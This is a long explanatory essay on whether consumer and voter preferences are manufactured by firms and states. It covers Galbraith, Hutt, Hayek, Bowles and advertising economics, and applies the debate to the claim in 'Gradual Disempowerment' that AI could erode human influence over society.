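# Manufactured preferences and the claim that human choices drive society

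## Human choices as the driver of society, and the objection

A manufactured preference is a want that a seller, a politician or some other interested party has deliberately created in the people who hold it. The idea challenges much economic and political thought, which starts from what consumers and voters want and treats firms and governments as responding to it. Critics have argued for more than a century that firms and governments also shape the wants they claim to serve. Economists call a preference endogenous when the system that supposedly responds to it has formed or changed it.

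Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that nobody steers society as a whole, but that people's ordinary buying, working, voting and believing still push it in directions they can live with. They fear that AI could end this influence by taking over the work and the decisions. If the critics of consumer choice are right that preferences are manufactured, people may have had little influence to lose.

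### What people are supposed to drive, and how

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the claim at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in these systems, without any sudden takeover. The paper starts from the assumption that the three systems are currently "fairly aligned" with people, and it defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the systems satisfy everyone or are just.

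Kulveit and colleagues describe two mechanisms that keep the systems aligned with human interests. The explicit one is that people vote, strike, boycott, give to causes, and buy from firms whose conduct they approve of. The implicit one is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, educated workers and a population that mostly obeys without coercion, so it has reason to school its citizens and grant them some rights. Ideas and customs spread only through people, so those that ruin their followers tend to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit mechanism matters more, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

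Buying does not fit neatly into either category. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the explicit mechanisms, yet they also say that implicit preferences, which show up in what people buy, mostly drive the economy. The sensible reading is that a boycotter steers the economy on purpose, while someone buying lunch does so without meaning to. Both supply what this report calls human input, meaning whatever people contribute to a social system by buying, working, voting or passing on culture, whether or not they intend the result.

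For the economy they offer two figures. US consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and the share of US GDP that goes to pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. They take these numbers to reflect an economy of "humans producing goods and services for other humans", with human preferences and human capabilities behind most of demand and most of supply. (The two shares divide the same total in different ways, one by what buyers spend on and the other by who receives the income, so nobody should add them together.)

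The figures do support the claim that money circulates through households, with people earning wages, spending them, and so keeping one another employed. AI threatens this part of the picture most directly, because workers replaced by machines lose the income that made them customers, unless someone redistributes it. None of this depends on where the customers' wants came from.

Whether shoppers formed their wants unaided matters a great deal to the question of who decides, but the 70% spending figure would be the same if an advertising agency had planted every one of those wants. Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that paying for a thing is different from choosing what is on offer. As Blokland summarises him in *Politics is no Match for Business*, the consumer holds only a veto. She can decline to buy, but the manufacturer takes the initiative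 to make a particular good. Firms also choose their technology, sites, investments and how they organise work, and market data do not dictate those choices. Spending is also a very unequal form of voting. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, observe that the richest buyers cast millions or even billions of votes for each one that the poorest cast. They add that much production was never subject to consumer choice. Military spending took about a fifth of the US federal budget for fiscal 2013, and they credit government programmes of this kind with jet aircraft, satellites and the internet, which civilians later used.

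Labour's 60% share of income has a similar limit. It measures what employers pay for work, and a warehouse worker who earns a wage does not thereby choose what goes into the boxes. The share does suggest that workers have leverage, because an economy that spends so much of its income on human work for decades evidently cannot do without it, and workers whom an employer cannot do without can refuse to do what it asks.

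Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real markets depart from the ideal, and mention monopolies, externalities, state intervention and unequal information. They do not mention there where consumers' wants come from. They address that only when they discuss culture, which they grant shapes preferences as well as reflecting them.

### The sovereign consumer

The economic half of their claim has a long history. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production". The American economist Frank Fetter suggested in 1905 that a market is a democracy in which every penny carries a vote. In 1922 the Austrian school economist Ludwig von Mises used the comparison to argue against socialists that consumers, not rich owners, control production.

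William Harold Hutt (1899–1988) gave the idea its usual name, consumer sovereignty. He trained at the London School of Economics and taught for most of his career in Cape Town. According to Desmarais-Tremblay (2020), in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, he used the term in a manuscript he circulated privately in 1931 and first used it in print in *Economists and the Public* (1936). By Hutt's definition, the consumer is sovereign as long as he has not given political institutions the social power he exercises by demanding goods or refusing to demand them. The term did not catch on at once, and the reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted he could not understand it.

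Later users of the term "consumer sovereignty" have often forgotten how little Hutt assumed about consumers. He meant it as an ideal for judging economic systems. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, stresses that Hutt was asking who should hold power in a free society and gave only passing attention to welfare or efficiency. Desmarais-Tremblay quotes him as saying that other people mould our tastes and desires, "deliberately (or incidentally)". Hutt doubted the social usefulness of persuasive advertising and found the popular taste of his day appalling. He still wanted society to defer to consumers, on grounds of liberty and tolerance, which do not depend on where a taste came from. His colleague Frederic Benham, in a 1938 textbook, compared the consumer to a monarch, who remains a monarch even when his slaves advise and cajole him.

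Rothenberg's (1968) encyclopaedia entry, *Consumer Sovereignty*, separates a normative principle, that one ought to judge an economy by how well it fulfils its consumers' wants, from a descriptive claim, that market economies do respond to those wants. Hutt defended a version of the norm. The descriptive claim became respectable with the help of an assumption that Hutt had not made. Fellner and Spash describe the textbook consumer as someone with stable and given preferences, who compares any two bundles of goods and picks the one she prefers. "Given" here means that the analysis begins with her tastes and does not ask how she came by them. This simplification is harmless for many purposes, but it settles in advance whether consumers drive production, since production can only follow wants that exist before it starts.

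Hutt's defence from liberty does not help Kulveit and colleagues, because their claim is descriptive. It requires that people's wants move the economy, but it does not require the whole textbook theory, and it is not limited to shoppers. Murray Rothbard, a free-market economist of the Austrian school, also looks beyond shoppers. In *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, published by the Mises Institute, he complains that the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" leaves out the worker who accepts lower pay for work he enjoys, and he prefers to speak of the sovereignty of the individual. The older phrase still has defenders. Cafe Hayek's *notes on consumer sovereignty and production* (2025) welcomed a special issue of *The Review of Austrian Economics* on Hutt's work.

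### The objection

The objection denies that wants come first. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. The economy, the media and the state form people's preferences.
2. People act on those preferences when they buy, work, vote and pass on beliefs.
3. So the human inputs that reach the economy, culture and state are themselves products of those systems.
4. An input that a system has itself produced does not independently drive what the system does.
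5. So human inputs do not independently drive outcomes.

Anyone who doubts the warnings about AI can add a sixth step: AI cannot take from people a control they never had.

Versions of this argument are old. According to Tadajewski's *Critical Reflections on the Marketing Concept and Consumer Sovereignty*, the economist Thorstein Veblen started from the pursuit of profit and concluded that business shapes the demand it then satisfies. John Kenneth Galbraith later named this process the dependence effect. In politics, Lindblom noticed that companies pay for advertising and educational material in praise of free enterprise. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books described the result as "circularity" in liberal democracies, because business shapes the preferences of voters, whose votes then shape policy. Joseph Schumpeter had already insisted that politicians shape and manipulate what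 voters want. Elster (1986) remarks that this blurs the line between a politics that adds up people's preferences and one that makes them.

The objection poses a further problem for Kulveit and colleagues in particular because of how they define alignment. If a system counts as aligned when it satisfies what people want, it can become aligned either by giving people what they want or by changing their wants to match what it provides. Rothenberg wrote that once wants are easy to manipulate from outside, it might be more efficient to produce whatever is cheap and then persuade consumers that this is exactly what they want. An economy that did so would count as highly aligned under the definition. But the argument is not always worded in terms of wants. The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment* refers to implicit alignment with "human interests", while the abstract of the conference version,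 *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), refers to "human preferences" instead. Persuasion can change what someone prefers far more easily than what is good for her, so the earlier steps of the objection weaken a claim about interests much less.

### How strong is the first premise?

The argument depends on what "form" means in its first step. It could mean that society influences what people want, that interested parties steer people's wants to their own advantage, or that interested parties determine what people want. Writers on both sides shift between these meanings, usually because the mildest is easy to establish and the most extreme is exciting.

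Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example of how farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, serve a buyer whom none of them set out to serve. Suppose a woman buys a cup every morning on her way to work.

Suppose a woman drinks coffee because her parents did and because offices in her city serve it. If she had grown up elsewhere, she would drink tea. Society has clearly influenced what she wants. Hutt did not deny this kind of influence, and neither do Kulveit and colleagues. But her choices still affect what gets produced. If she goes off coffee or finds the new blend bitter, the café sells one cup fewer, and if enough people agree with her, the effect reaches the farm. Her taste has causes, but the café did not shape it for its own benefit. An input that has causes can still drive a system, as long as it varies for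 reasons the system does not control. On the influence reading, then, the fourth step of the argument fails, because it requires a sense of "independently" that no human choice has ever met.

Now suppose that a coffee chain has been advertising to her. Rothenberg says that when a person's choices miss her wants, advertising can move the arrow or move the target. If the chain tells her that its shop on the next corner uses the beans she already likes, it has moved the arrow, and her purchases now serve her own want better than before. If it gets her to feel that a large sweet drink in a branded cup belongs to the sort of person she would like to be, it has moved the target. (Rothenberg admits that the line between informing and persuading is almost impossible to draw in practice.) On this bending reading, her daily purchase reflects partly her thirst, her budget and her own liking for coffee,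 and partly what the chain has led her to want. This threatens the claim that people drive the economy, but only by degrees. Some portion of that 70% of GDP reflects the sellers' own influence, and how much is a matter for measurement.

Finally, suppose the chain could make her want anything it had in stock, so that if chicory were cheaper this year she would crave chicory. The chain would then learn nothing from her purchases except how well its campaign had worked. She would still be choosing, like Benham's monarch, but the chain would determine everything she chose. In this case the objection succeeds as stated, at least for buying, and it would also succeed for voting if parties or their donors had that kind of power over voters.

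Even so, the objection would not refute everything Kulveit and colleagues say. The chain that determines her wants still needs her to have money, so somebody has to employ her. It also needs growers to pick the beans and a barista who turns up. A system that runs on human labour has to keep enough people fed, healthy and more or less willing, whatever it has led them to want. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit mechanism is the more important of the two, but its effect alone is modest. They concede that societies which depended on their people have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, and they claim only that such systems eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That is far short of a society that broadly gives people what they want. To reach that conclusion, they need people to have wants that the system did not simply create for itself.

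## Galbraith's argument that production creates the wants it satisfies

In *The Affluent Society*, the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) made the best-known case that an economy creates the wants people bring to it, at least for a large share of what a rich country produces. He called this process the dependence effect. He was asking why a country that already has plenty should still treat producing more as its most urgent business, not who controls the economy, so his answer bears on control only with an added premise.

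### The dependence effect

Galbraith starts from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. More bread meant less hunger and perhaps a longer life in early nineteenth-century England, but another loaf hardly matters in the modern United States. People with all the bread they want spend their money on other things, which are presumably less pressing because people came to them later. One would therefore expect production as a whole to matter less as a country grows richer.

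Economists, he says, escaped this conclusion in two ways. They refused to compare a man's satisfactions at different times, on the ground that the man who now buys luxuries is no longer the man who once needed a roof that did not leak. They also took wants as given. Galbraith concedes that he cannot refute the refusal to compare, since nobody can prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car. He attacks the habit of taking wants as given, and his reasoning goes like this:

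1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that production satisfies.
2. Wants can support that case only if they arise independently of the production.
3. In an affluent society, the process that satisfies wants also creates many of them.
4. So satisfying those wants does not show that the extra production was worth having.

Galbraith illustrates the second step with a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion, one day for silk shirts and another for chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, anyone who finds him the goods does him a service. But if the man has cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase stirs them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thinks a society can have an admirable case for satisfying even strange or immoral wants, but that the case fails when production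 creates those wants, because it then "only fills a void that it has itself created".

The third step is the argument's main factual claim, and Galbraith supports it with two processes. One is emulation, which he calls passive because nobody has to intend it. John Maynard Keynes had distinguished the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have from the needs they feel because they want to be above their neighbours, and had remarked that the second kind may have no limit. The economist James Duesenberry went further in 1949. He argued that in a society that makes a higher standard of living one of its chief goals, the desire for better goods can drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods are supposed to meet. Galbraith takes this to mean that a society that prizes its ability to produce judges people by what they own, so as it produces more, people must own more to keep the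 same standing, and therefore want more.

In a later edition, Galbraith added a note on a statistical study of American demand by Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor (1970), which found that for most products past consumption mattered more than price or income. He took this as further support. The finding counts against treating tastes as fixed, but it shows habit, and people can form a habit around something they chose for their own reasons.

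In the other, active process, producers pay for advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, Galbraith says, is to create wants that did not exist before. A new consumer product needs a campaign to arouse interest in it, and a firm that plans to expand output must also plan to expand its advertising budget. The fortieth-anniversary edition puts total American advertising at about $110 billion in 1987, though Galbraith grants that not all of it went into creating wants. The total shows that firms expected a return, but not whether that return came from new wants or from customers taken from other firms, which researchers have had to measure separately. In a note, he accepts that firms also advertise to compete, but replies that they can manipulate consumers on any significant scale only where the need is weak to begin with.

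This is where the hungry man comes in. A man who is hungry, Galbraith writes, need never be told that he needs food, and no advertising agency could talk him out of it. Persuasion works only on people so far from physical want that they do not already know what they want. He uses the point to explain why the dependence effect grows with affluence. He also uses it to argue that wants which advertisers can create cannot be very urgent, and this is a separate argument from the one about the loop. It is also more exposed, because people may need prompting to want something that turns out to matter a great deal to them. (Friedrich Hayek called the step from a want's origin to its unimportance a non sequitur in 1961.)

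Galbraith's formal conclusion is fairly cautious. As a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them, so we can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. Their welfare "may be the same", because the additional goods satisfy additional wants and the gap between what people have and what they want does not change.

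Galbraith argues that demand for contrived goods would not exist if nobody had contrived it, so their utility "ex contrivance" (without contrivance) is zero. He adds that this need only be true of a substantial part of goods, not all of them. To see why, suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people would want 80 without any persuasion. Those 80 may be precious, but people already have them, so they are not a reason to raise output from 100 to 110. If the extra ten units are like the last 20, they will satisfy only wants that somebody must first create. The argument therefore concerns the last part of output and any additions to it, and it assumes that contrived goods are the ones found there.

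The zero describes only what the goods would be worth to people whom nobody had persuaded. Actual buyers have heard the advertisements and may enjoy the goods a good deal. They gain nothing overall only if the advertisements first reduced their satisfaction by about as much as the purchase then raised it. Galbraith gives no evidence that the two effects balance so closely, and his own "may be the same" does not require it.

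### Worthless output and uncontrolled output

Galbraith compares the defenders of production to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. The comparison is a good illustration of effort that gets nowhere, but it doesn't illustrate powerlessness well, because the wheel would slow down if the squirrel did.

Whether output is worth having is a separate question from whether people control it. If each household on a street buys a larger car because the neighbours did, nobody's standing improves, so by Galbraith's reasoning the larger cars may have added nothing to anyone's welfare. Yet the purchases still direct steel and labour into making cars, and those resources would have gone into pianos if the households had bought pianos instead. By contrast, in a hungry town whose only baker will bake nothing but rye, every loaf does a great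 deal of good, but the people eating it have almost no say in what the baker makes.

The dependence effect does not by itself show that people do not drive the economy. That conclusion also requires that whoever creates a want determines what it is for and how strongly people feel it, so that firms would have produced much the same things whatever people had been inclined to want. Emulation does not meet this condition, because the neighbours whose cars set the fashion are people too, and firms need not have decided what they like. Advertising could meet it if advertisers were powerful enough. *The Affluent Society* shows at most that advertisers can create wants where none was pressing, which leaves open how far they can choose the wants.

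### The accepted and revised sequences

Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) comes much closer to supplying the premise. The book is about the few hundred large corporations he calls the planning system, and the managers, engineers and other specialists who run them, whom he calls the technostructure. He argues that these firms cannot risk leaving demand to consumers.

The reason is technological. A modern car or aircraft ties up capital and skilled staff for years before the firm sells one, so the firm cannot let its prices fluctuate unpredictably. Large firms in the same industry therefore keep prices steady, usually without openly agreeing to do so. But when demand drops, the price no longer falls to bring buyers back, so the quantity sold swings more widely. A firm that controls its price must then also control how much people buy at that price.

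In what Galbraith calls the accepted sequence, which is the one in the textbooks, consumers take the initiative. They buy what they want, firms follow the profits, and instructions pass from the individual to the market to the producer. In his revised sequence, control runs from the producer to the consumer. The firm controls its prices, manages what consumers buy at those prices, and shapes the social attitudes of the people it supposedly serves.

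In Galbraith's description of the accepted sequence, the consumer's wants may originate within himself or come to him from his environment. A taste picked up from neighbours therefore still belongs to the accepted sequence, though in 1958 Galbraith had counted it as part of the dependence effect. His later contrast depends on whether the producer directs the consumer, and a want can come from outside a person without coming from the firm that profits from it.

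In Galbraith's account, a firm manages demand by first building up loyal customers who buy its brand more or less automatically. When sales slip, it changes its advertising, its packaging or the product, and keeps testing until customers respond. Its rivals do the same, and the result is a rough balance in which each firm with enough money to keep competing holds a fairly dependable share of the market. Radio and television make this possible on a large scale because they reach people who do not read and hold their attention without effort. Galbraith stresses that the system manages consumers as a mass, not individually. Anyone determined enough can opt out, but too few people do so to upset the plan.

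Orthodox economists explained advertising as a costly deadlock in which detergent makers, for example, spend fortunes taking customers from each other and none gains. Galbraith answers that if advertising can move buyers between brands of soap, it can also move them between soap and other goods, and so bring more money to everyone who advertises. He thinks even a car maker with no competitors would have to advertise, or people might find other ways to travel and other things to spend their income on.

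All this shows why large firms would want to manage demand, and that they try, but it shows less about how far they succeed. This is partly because Galbraith defines the management of demand so widely, including product design, model changes and even a product's performance. He opens his chapter on the subject with a passage from *Fortune*, according to which the drug and toiletries company Bristol-Myers ordinarily begins with extensive consumer testing and only then asks its laboratories for a product to match. That could be a firm planning its market, but it could equally be a firm finding out what people want and then making it, which is the accepted sequence. When a company redesigns a car because the old one is not selling, it is responding to buyers, so it is odd to count the redesign as evidence that the company manages their demand.

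Galbraith accepts that producers' control is incomplete. He says that the accepted sequence still rules outside the large corporations, and that even inside the planning system consumers can reject persuasion and force the producer to give way. The two sequences exist side by side, he writes, "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". His critics often cited the Edsel, a car that Ford launched with great effort in the late 1950s and that the public would not buy. He replied that it showed only that the planning of demand is imperfect, and that people remember the Edsel because such failures are rare. The reply is fair, since one failure cannot refute a claim about what usually happens. But his claim is then about degree, and firms that usually sell what they make could be very good at persuading consumers or very good at guessing what they already want.

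So the book supports a weaker version of the missing premise than the objection needs. Producers shape wants to their own advantage, but consumers keep some power to refuse, and Galbraith doesn't say how much.

Galbraith also argues that advertising helps make people willing to work, which bears on Kulveit and colleagues' point that the systems need willing workers. Besides selling particular brands, advertisers tell people from morning until night that goods are indispensable. Without that, he suggests, people in a rich country might lose interest in acquiring more, work less, and spend less reliably. The planning system needs someone who "works reliably because he is always in need of more", and its advertising helps to create him. If this is right, advertising makes workers less inclined to use their leverage, though they still have it. A corporation that didn't need workers would have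 no reason to keep them wanting things. Galbraith presents his claim as a plausible conjecture about how people would behave without advertising, and he has no comparison to test it with.

### Tastes that nobody set out to create

In both books, sellers with a motive shape what people want. In the early 1970s the economist Herbert Gintis developed a wider version of the argument without the seller, asking how economic institutions themselves affect wants. In a 1974 article he took up the problem this creates for judging welfare, since an economy's success in satisfying preferences is an awkward test when the economy has helped to form them. His frequent co-author Bowles (1998) carried the project further in *Endogenous Preferences*, a long review of the evidence, which he says develops the research agenda suggested by Gintis's papers of 1971 and 1972.

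Bowles begins with Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and owing nothing to one another. Bowles thinks economists have mostly kept to this fiction. He proposes instead that a society's rules for distributing goods, whether through markets, families, bureaucracies or gifts, also determine whom people meet, on what terms, and what they must do to earn a living. He suggests that these dealings shape people's values and tastes. He sets aside the kind of emulation that interested Duesenberry. He grants that advertising and indoctrination matter, but says that other influences look at least as powerful where researchers have compared the two.

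He uses "preference" for any attribute of a person that serves as a reason for what she does, including values, habits and moral commitments as well as tastes. He holds that an institution has changed someone's preferences only if the change stays with her in situations where the institution is absent. If a shop raises its prices and a customer buys less, the shop has changed her behaviour but not her preferences.

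One of Bowles's five mechanisms is the effect of reward on motivation. Markets mostly work by exchange, and psychologists have found in many experiments that people who do something to get a reward tend to like doing it less. Bowles reports that the reward can be tiny or purely symbolic, provided that people understand it as payment for the activity. The usual explanation is that people want to feel competent and in charge of what they do, and payment weakens that feeling. Bowles cites a field experiment by William Upton (1974) with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people with a strong record of giving, those offered money were substantially less likely to donate than those offered nothing. Among people with little initial motivation, money seemed to help, though the difference was not statistically significant.

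The donors' result fits the theory, but it does not meet Bowles's own condition very well, because it shows what people did while the offer stood, not whether they cared less about giving blood afterwards. The mechanism is also not unique to markets. Bowles notes that close supervision, deadlines and threats of punishment have similar effects, and that the wide choice markets offer may even strengthen people's sense of being in charge. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, later surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives commonly interact with altruism and other social motives, often crowding them out and sometimes reinforcing them.

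Institutions can also change norms without directly changing anyone's motives. Bowles treats preferences as traits that people learn from one another, so a trait spreads when those who have it do well or when many others already have it. Institutions affect which traits spread by affecting who deals with whom. Bowles uses a number δ between 0 and 1 to measure how strongly people with the same trait tend to meet one another. If a fraction p of the population has a trait, the chance that one person with the trait meets another is δ + (1 − δ)p. People meet at random when δ is 0, and δ is higher when people with the same trait live in the same village or belong to the same network.

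A small calculation with invented payoffs shows the difference this makes. Suppose people are either honest or cheats. Two honest people who trade get 3 each, and two cheats get 1 each. When a cheat trades with an honest person, the cheat gets 4 and the honest person gets 0. Let 30% of people be honest. If everyone trades with strangers at random, an honest person averages 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and a cheat averages 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9, so cheating spreads. Now let δ be 0.5. An honest person meets another honest person 65% of the time and averages 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, while a cheat meets an honest person only 15% of the time and averages 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.45. Honesty now spreads, although nobody has preached or advertised it and the payoff from each kind of trade is the same as before.

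Bowles argues that ideal markets, where strangers deal once and part, lower δ and give people fewer chances to punish a cheat or benefit from a good reputation. He calls these conjectures, since a proper test would have to compare whole populations under different institutions. The mathematics shows that institutions could form preferences in this way, but the size of the effect in any actual society is still unknown.

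This wider version makes the first premise of the objection, that the economy forms people's preferences, harder to deny, because the premise no longer depends on the skill of advertisers. It gives less support to the conclusion that people lack influence. When a market makes people less trusting, nobody has chosen that result, and it isn't a way of selling them a product. A consumer whose tastes formed this way can therefore still be at the start of the accepted sequence.

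She can also affect the institution that formed her. A contract cannot specify everything, such as how hard an employee will work, so employers and traders also rely on trust and a work ethic. Bowles points out that markets may erode the traits that make exchange run smoothly where contracts are incomplete. A textbook chapter by Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Endogenous Preferences*, models institutions and preferences as evolving together, each influencing the other. On this view, a firm whose workers have learned from the labour market to do no more than they must will have to supervise them more closely, pay them more or organise the work differently. The firm would then be responding to a preference that the market helped to create.

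## The economists' replies, from Hayek to Becker

Economists could answer Galbraith by arguing that people gain from goods they would never have wanted unprompted, or that people's own tastes still steer what firms make. Most replies make the first argument, because Galbraith had attacked the value of extra output, but Kulveit and colleagues need the second. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and critic of socialism, defends it most directly in a few paragraphs of a short essay, where he also makes an important concession.

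### Why a learned want can still matter

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts most of what Galbraith says about where wants come from. He thinks innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he rejects the inference that a want is unimportant if a person would not have had it on her own.

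Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote some, and no reader is born with a taste for Jane Austen or Anthony Trollope. Schools try to instil such tastes in children, and even employ writers to do it. In Galbraith's terms, the production of novels creates the want for them, so novels have no utility without contrivance. Hayek considers this absurd, and he is right that an argument implying literature is worthless must contain a mistake.

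Hayek thinks the rest of Galbraith's case falls with it, but that is less clear. A defender of Galbraith can still try to say what novels have that a heavily advertised soft drink lacks. Perhaps people who have lived with and without novels would rather have them, or perhaps novelists don't need to make anyone feel inadequate to find readers. But both answers depend on what a want does for the person who has it, and a want could pass or fail that test wherever it came from. So Hayek has shown that a want's origin alone doesn't make it unimportant, but not that the goods Galbraith had in mind are worth making.

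In a separate reply about status, he says that Europeans of his generation knew people who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance. Their choice may have been foolish, but it didn't show that they had more income than they could use wisely. In the same way, people whom sellers persuade to spend badly may still have important needs, so Galbraith cannot infer from some silly purchases that a country has little use for more output.

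All this concerns welfare. The argument from novels would work equally well in a country where a single state publisher decides what people read, so it cannot show that readers influence publishing.

### Why no producer decides alone

Hayek argues that producers influence wants but do not determine them, and he begins by objecting to Galbraith's wording. Galbraith says that wants depend on production, that they are its fruits, and that production creates them. He avoids saying that producers determine what people want, but Hayek thinks Galbraith's conclusion relies on readers taking him to mean that.

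Hayek argues that producers are only one of many influences on what people want. Someone without a firm habit looks at what her neighbours do and at what shops, catalogues and advertisements offer, then picks what she likes best. Every producer tries to sway her, but his success depends on what his rivals do and on much else. Hayek calls the producers' efforts "joint but uncoordinated".

Hayek then concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thinks no actual producer can do this. But the concession makes his defence of the market depend partly on how much power sellers have, which he does not measure. Even someone who agreed with the whole essay in 1961 would have to reconsider if a seller gained the power to determine what consumers want.

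The essay also doesn't address the possibility that producers have a common effect on a person's wants even if no single producer determines them. Hayek's point about coordination doesn't cover this case, because firms that all want the public to buy more don't need to coordinate.

### What rival sellers cancel and what they don't

A toy model invented for this report, with made-up numbers, makes the gap easier to see.

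Let x stand for a person's taste on some scale, and let "own" be the point where her taste would rest if no seller tried to influence her. In each period her taste moves part of the way back towards that point and part of the way towards the point where a seller is pushing it:

change in x = h(own − x) + a(push − x)

Here h measures how strongly her own taste reasserts itself, and a measures how strongly the seller pulls. Her taste stops moving when the two terms add up to zero, which happens at

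x = (h·own + a·push) / (h + a)

If own = 0, push = 100, h = 0.20 and a = 0.05, her taste starts at 0, moves to 5 in the first period, then to 8.75, then to about 11.6, and settles at 20. The seller has moved her taste a fifth of the way to his target because his pull is a fifth of the total (0.05 out of 0.25). If he stops advertising, her taste falls to 16, then 12.8, and eventually to 0.

Hayek's concession describes what happens when h is 0. Nothing pulls her back, so even this weak campaign eventually takes her to 100. But there is no sharp line between that case and the ordinary one. With h at 0.01, she settles at about 83. The seller has not quite determined her taste, but it would be odd to say that she was still in charge of it.

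Now add a rival. One brand pushes her towards +100 and the other towards −100, each with a = 0.05. The pushes cancel:

x = (0.20·0 + 0.05·100 − 0.05·100) / 0.30 = 0

This is Hayek's point about brands. Neither firm gets its way, however much each spends, as long as the two are evenly matched.

The cancelling isn't quite as harmless as it looks. Suppose she has a mild preference of her own for one brand, so that own = 30. Without advertising she would stay at 30. With two evenly matched campaigns she settles at 6/0.30 = 20, because her own taste now makes up only two-thirds of the total pull. (This depends on treating an advertisement as a pull towards a particular position. If advertisements were nudges of a fixed size, opposite nudges would leave her exactly at 30.)

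Another scale measures how much she wants to spend, as opposed to saving the money or working less and never earning it. Here both brands push her in the same direction, towards +100, and she settles at 10/0.30, or about 33. With ten sellers she would settle at about 71. Adding competitors protects her from any one brand but also increases the pressure on her to spend. This is Galbraith's point about consumption as a whole, and Hayek's reply does not weaken it.

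Whether the model describes an actual economy depends on whether soap advertisements push people to spend more in general, or only to buy one soap instead of another. The model assumes that both effects are equally strong. Real buyers also have limited incomes, and banks and pension companies advertise saving.

There is fairly good evidence that advertising by rival brands cancels out. Bagwell's survey of the field, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003), describes a study by Jean-Jacques Lambin (1976) of 107 brands in eight Western European countries. Lambin found that a brand's advertising raised its own sales, that its rivals' advertising lowered them, and that rivals tended to respond with more advertising of their own. He found only limited support for the idea that advertising increases an industry's total sales. Other studies disagree with each other on this. Advertising went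 with higher industry sales of American cars and oranges but not of instant coffee in Britain, and studies of American cigarettes reached opposite conclusions.

These industry figures lie between the two scales in the model. If orange growers sell more oranges, people may be buying fewer apples, so a rise in industry sales does not necessarily mean that total spending rose. Flat sales in one industry also do not show that advertising in general has no effect on total spending.

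Hayek also thought that even if a consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of the people around her would soon offset the harm. The model can include this as a third pull, of strength 0.25, towards the average taste of her friends. If she alone sees the campaign and her friends stay at 0, she settles at 5/0.50 = 10, half as far as before. But if her friends see it too, everybody settles at 20, as they would without each other's influence. Hayek notes that the consumers whom a producer wins over become an example to the rest. So in this model friends protect her from a campaign they haven't seen, but Galbraith was writing about national television, which her friends would probably see too.

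### Advertising as information

Another group of economists, many associated with the University of Chicago, argued in the 1960s that advertising mostly tells people things they need to know. This reply would defend the claims about both welfare and influence. George Stigler pointed out in 1961 that shoppers often pay different prices for the same thing because finding the cheapest seller takes time and effort. An advertisement that states a price saves them some of that effort and makes it harder for expensive shops to keep their prices high.

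Bagwell sets out a simple version based on the work of Gerard Butters (1977). A firm sends A advertisements at random to N consumers, and only those who receive one can buy the product. When N is large, the share of consumers who know about the product is close to 1 − e^(−A/N). If the firm sends as many advertisements as there are consumers, about 63% of them hear of the product, and if it sends twice as many, about 86% do. Advertising leaves what each consumer would buy at each price unchanged and only lets her act on wants she already had, so the more the firm advertises, the more people's wants affect what it makes.

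Many advertisements state no price and describe no feature, which is a problem for the view that advertising informs buyers. In the 1970s, Phillip Nelson offered an answer for goods that people can judge only by trying them, such as shampoo. A firm gains most from a first purchase if the customer will come back, so the firms with the most reason to advertise should be those whose products people will like. He stressed that customers don't have to work this out, because advertising will tend to lead them to the better products even if they respond to it without thinking.

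Richard Schmalensee pointed out in 1978 that Nelson's argument can fail. If a poor product is cheap to make, its maker earns more on each extra sale and may have a stronger reason to advertise. So Nelson's conclusion depends on which firms advertise in a given market.

Some evidence also counts against Galbraith's view that advertising secures big firms a loyal following and dependable market shares. Lester Telser's 1964 study of food, soap and cosmetics found that market shares were less stable where firms advertised more heavily. Not all later researchers agreed with him, but Bagwell tentatively concludes that the studies give no strong evidence that advertising consistently creates loyalty or stabilises shares.

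Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series by a commentator on the advertising business released in July 2026, updates the view of advertising as information in an extended reply to Galbraith. According to the series, the dependence effect made sense when everyone saw the same detergent commercial, but online shops now list hundreds of millions of products, more than anyone can browse. Personalised advertising uses people's past behaviour and an auction for their attention to find the few who would want a particular product. It is supposed to direct existing demand rather than create it, though the series allows that persuasion still plays some part.

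This reasonably explains why a maker of strategy games pays to reach people who play them, but it doesn't establish the general claim. An auction of this sort favours the advertiser who expects to earn most from showing an advertisement to a given person. That person may be a good prospect because she already wants the product or because she is easy to persuade. The same bid would win in either case, so nobody can tell from the auction which is true.

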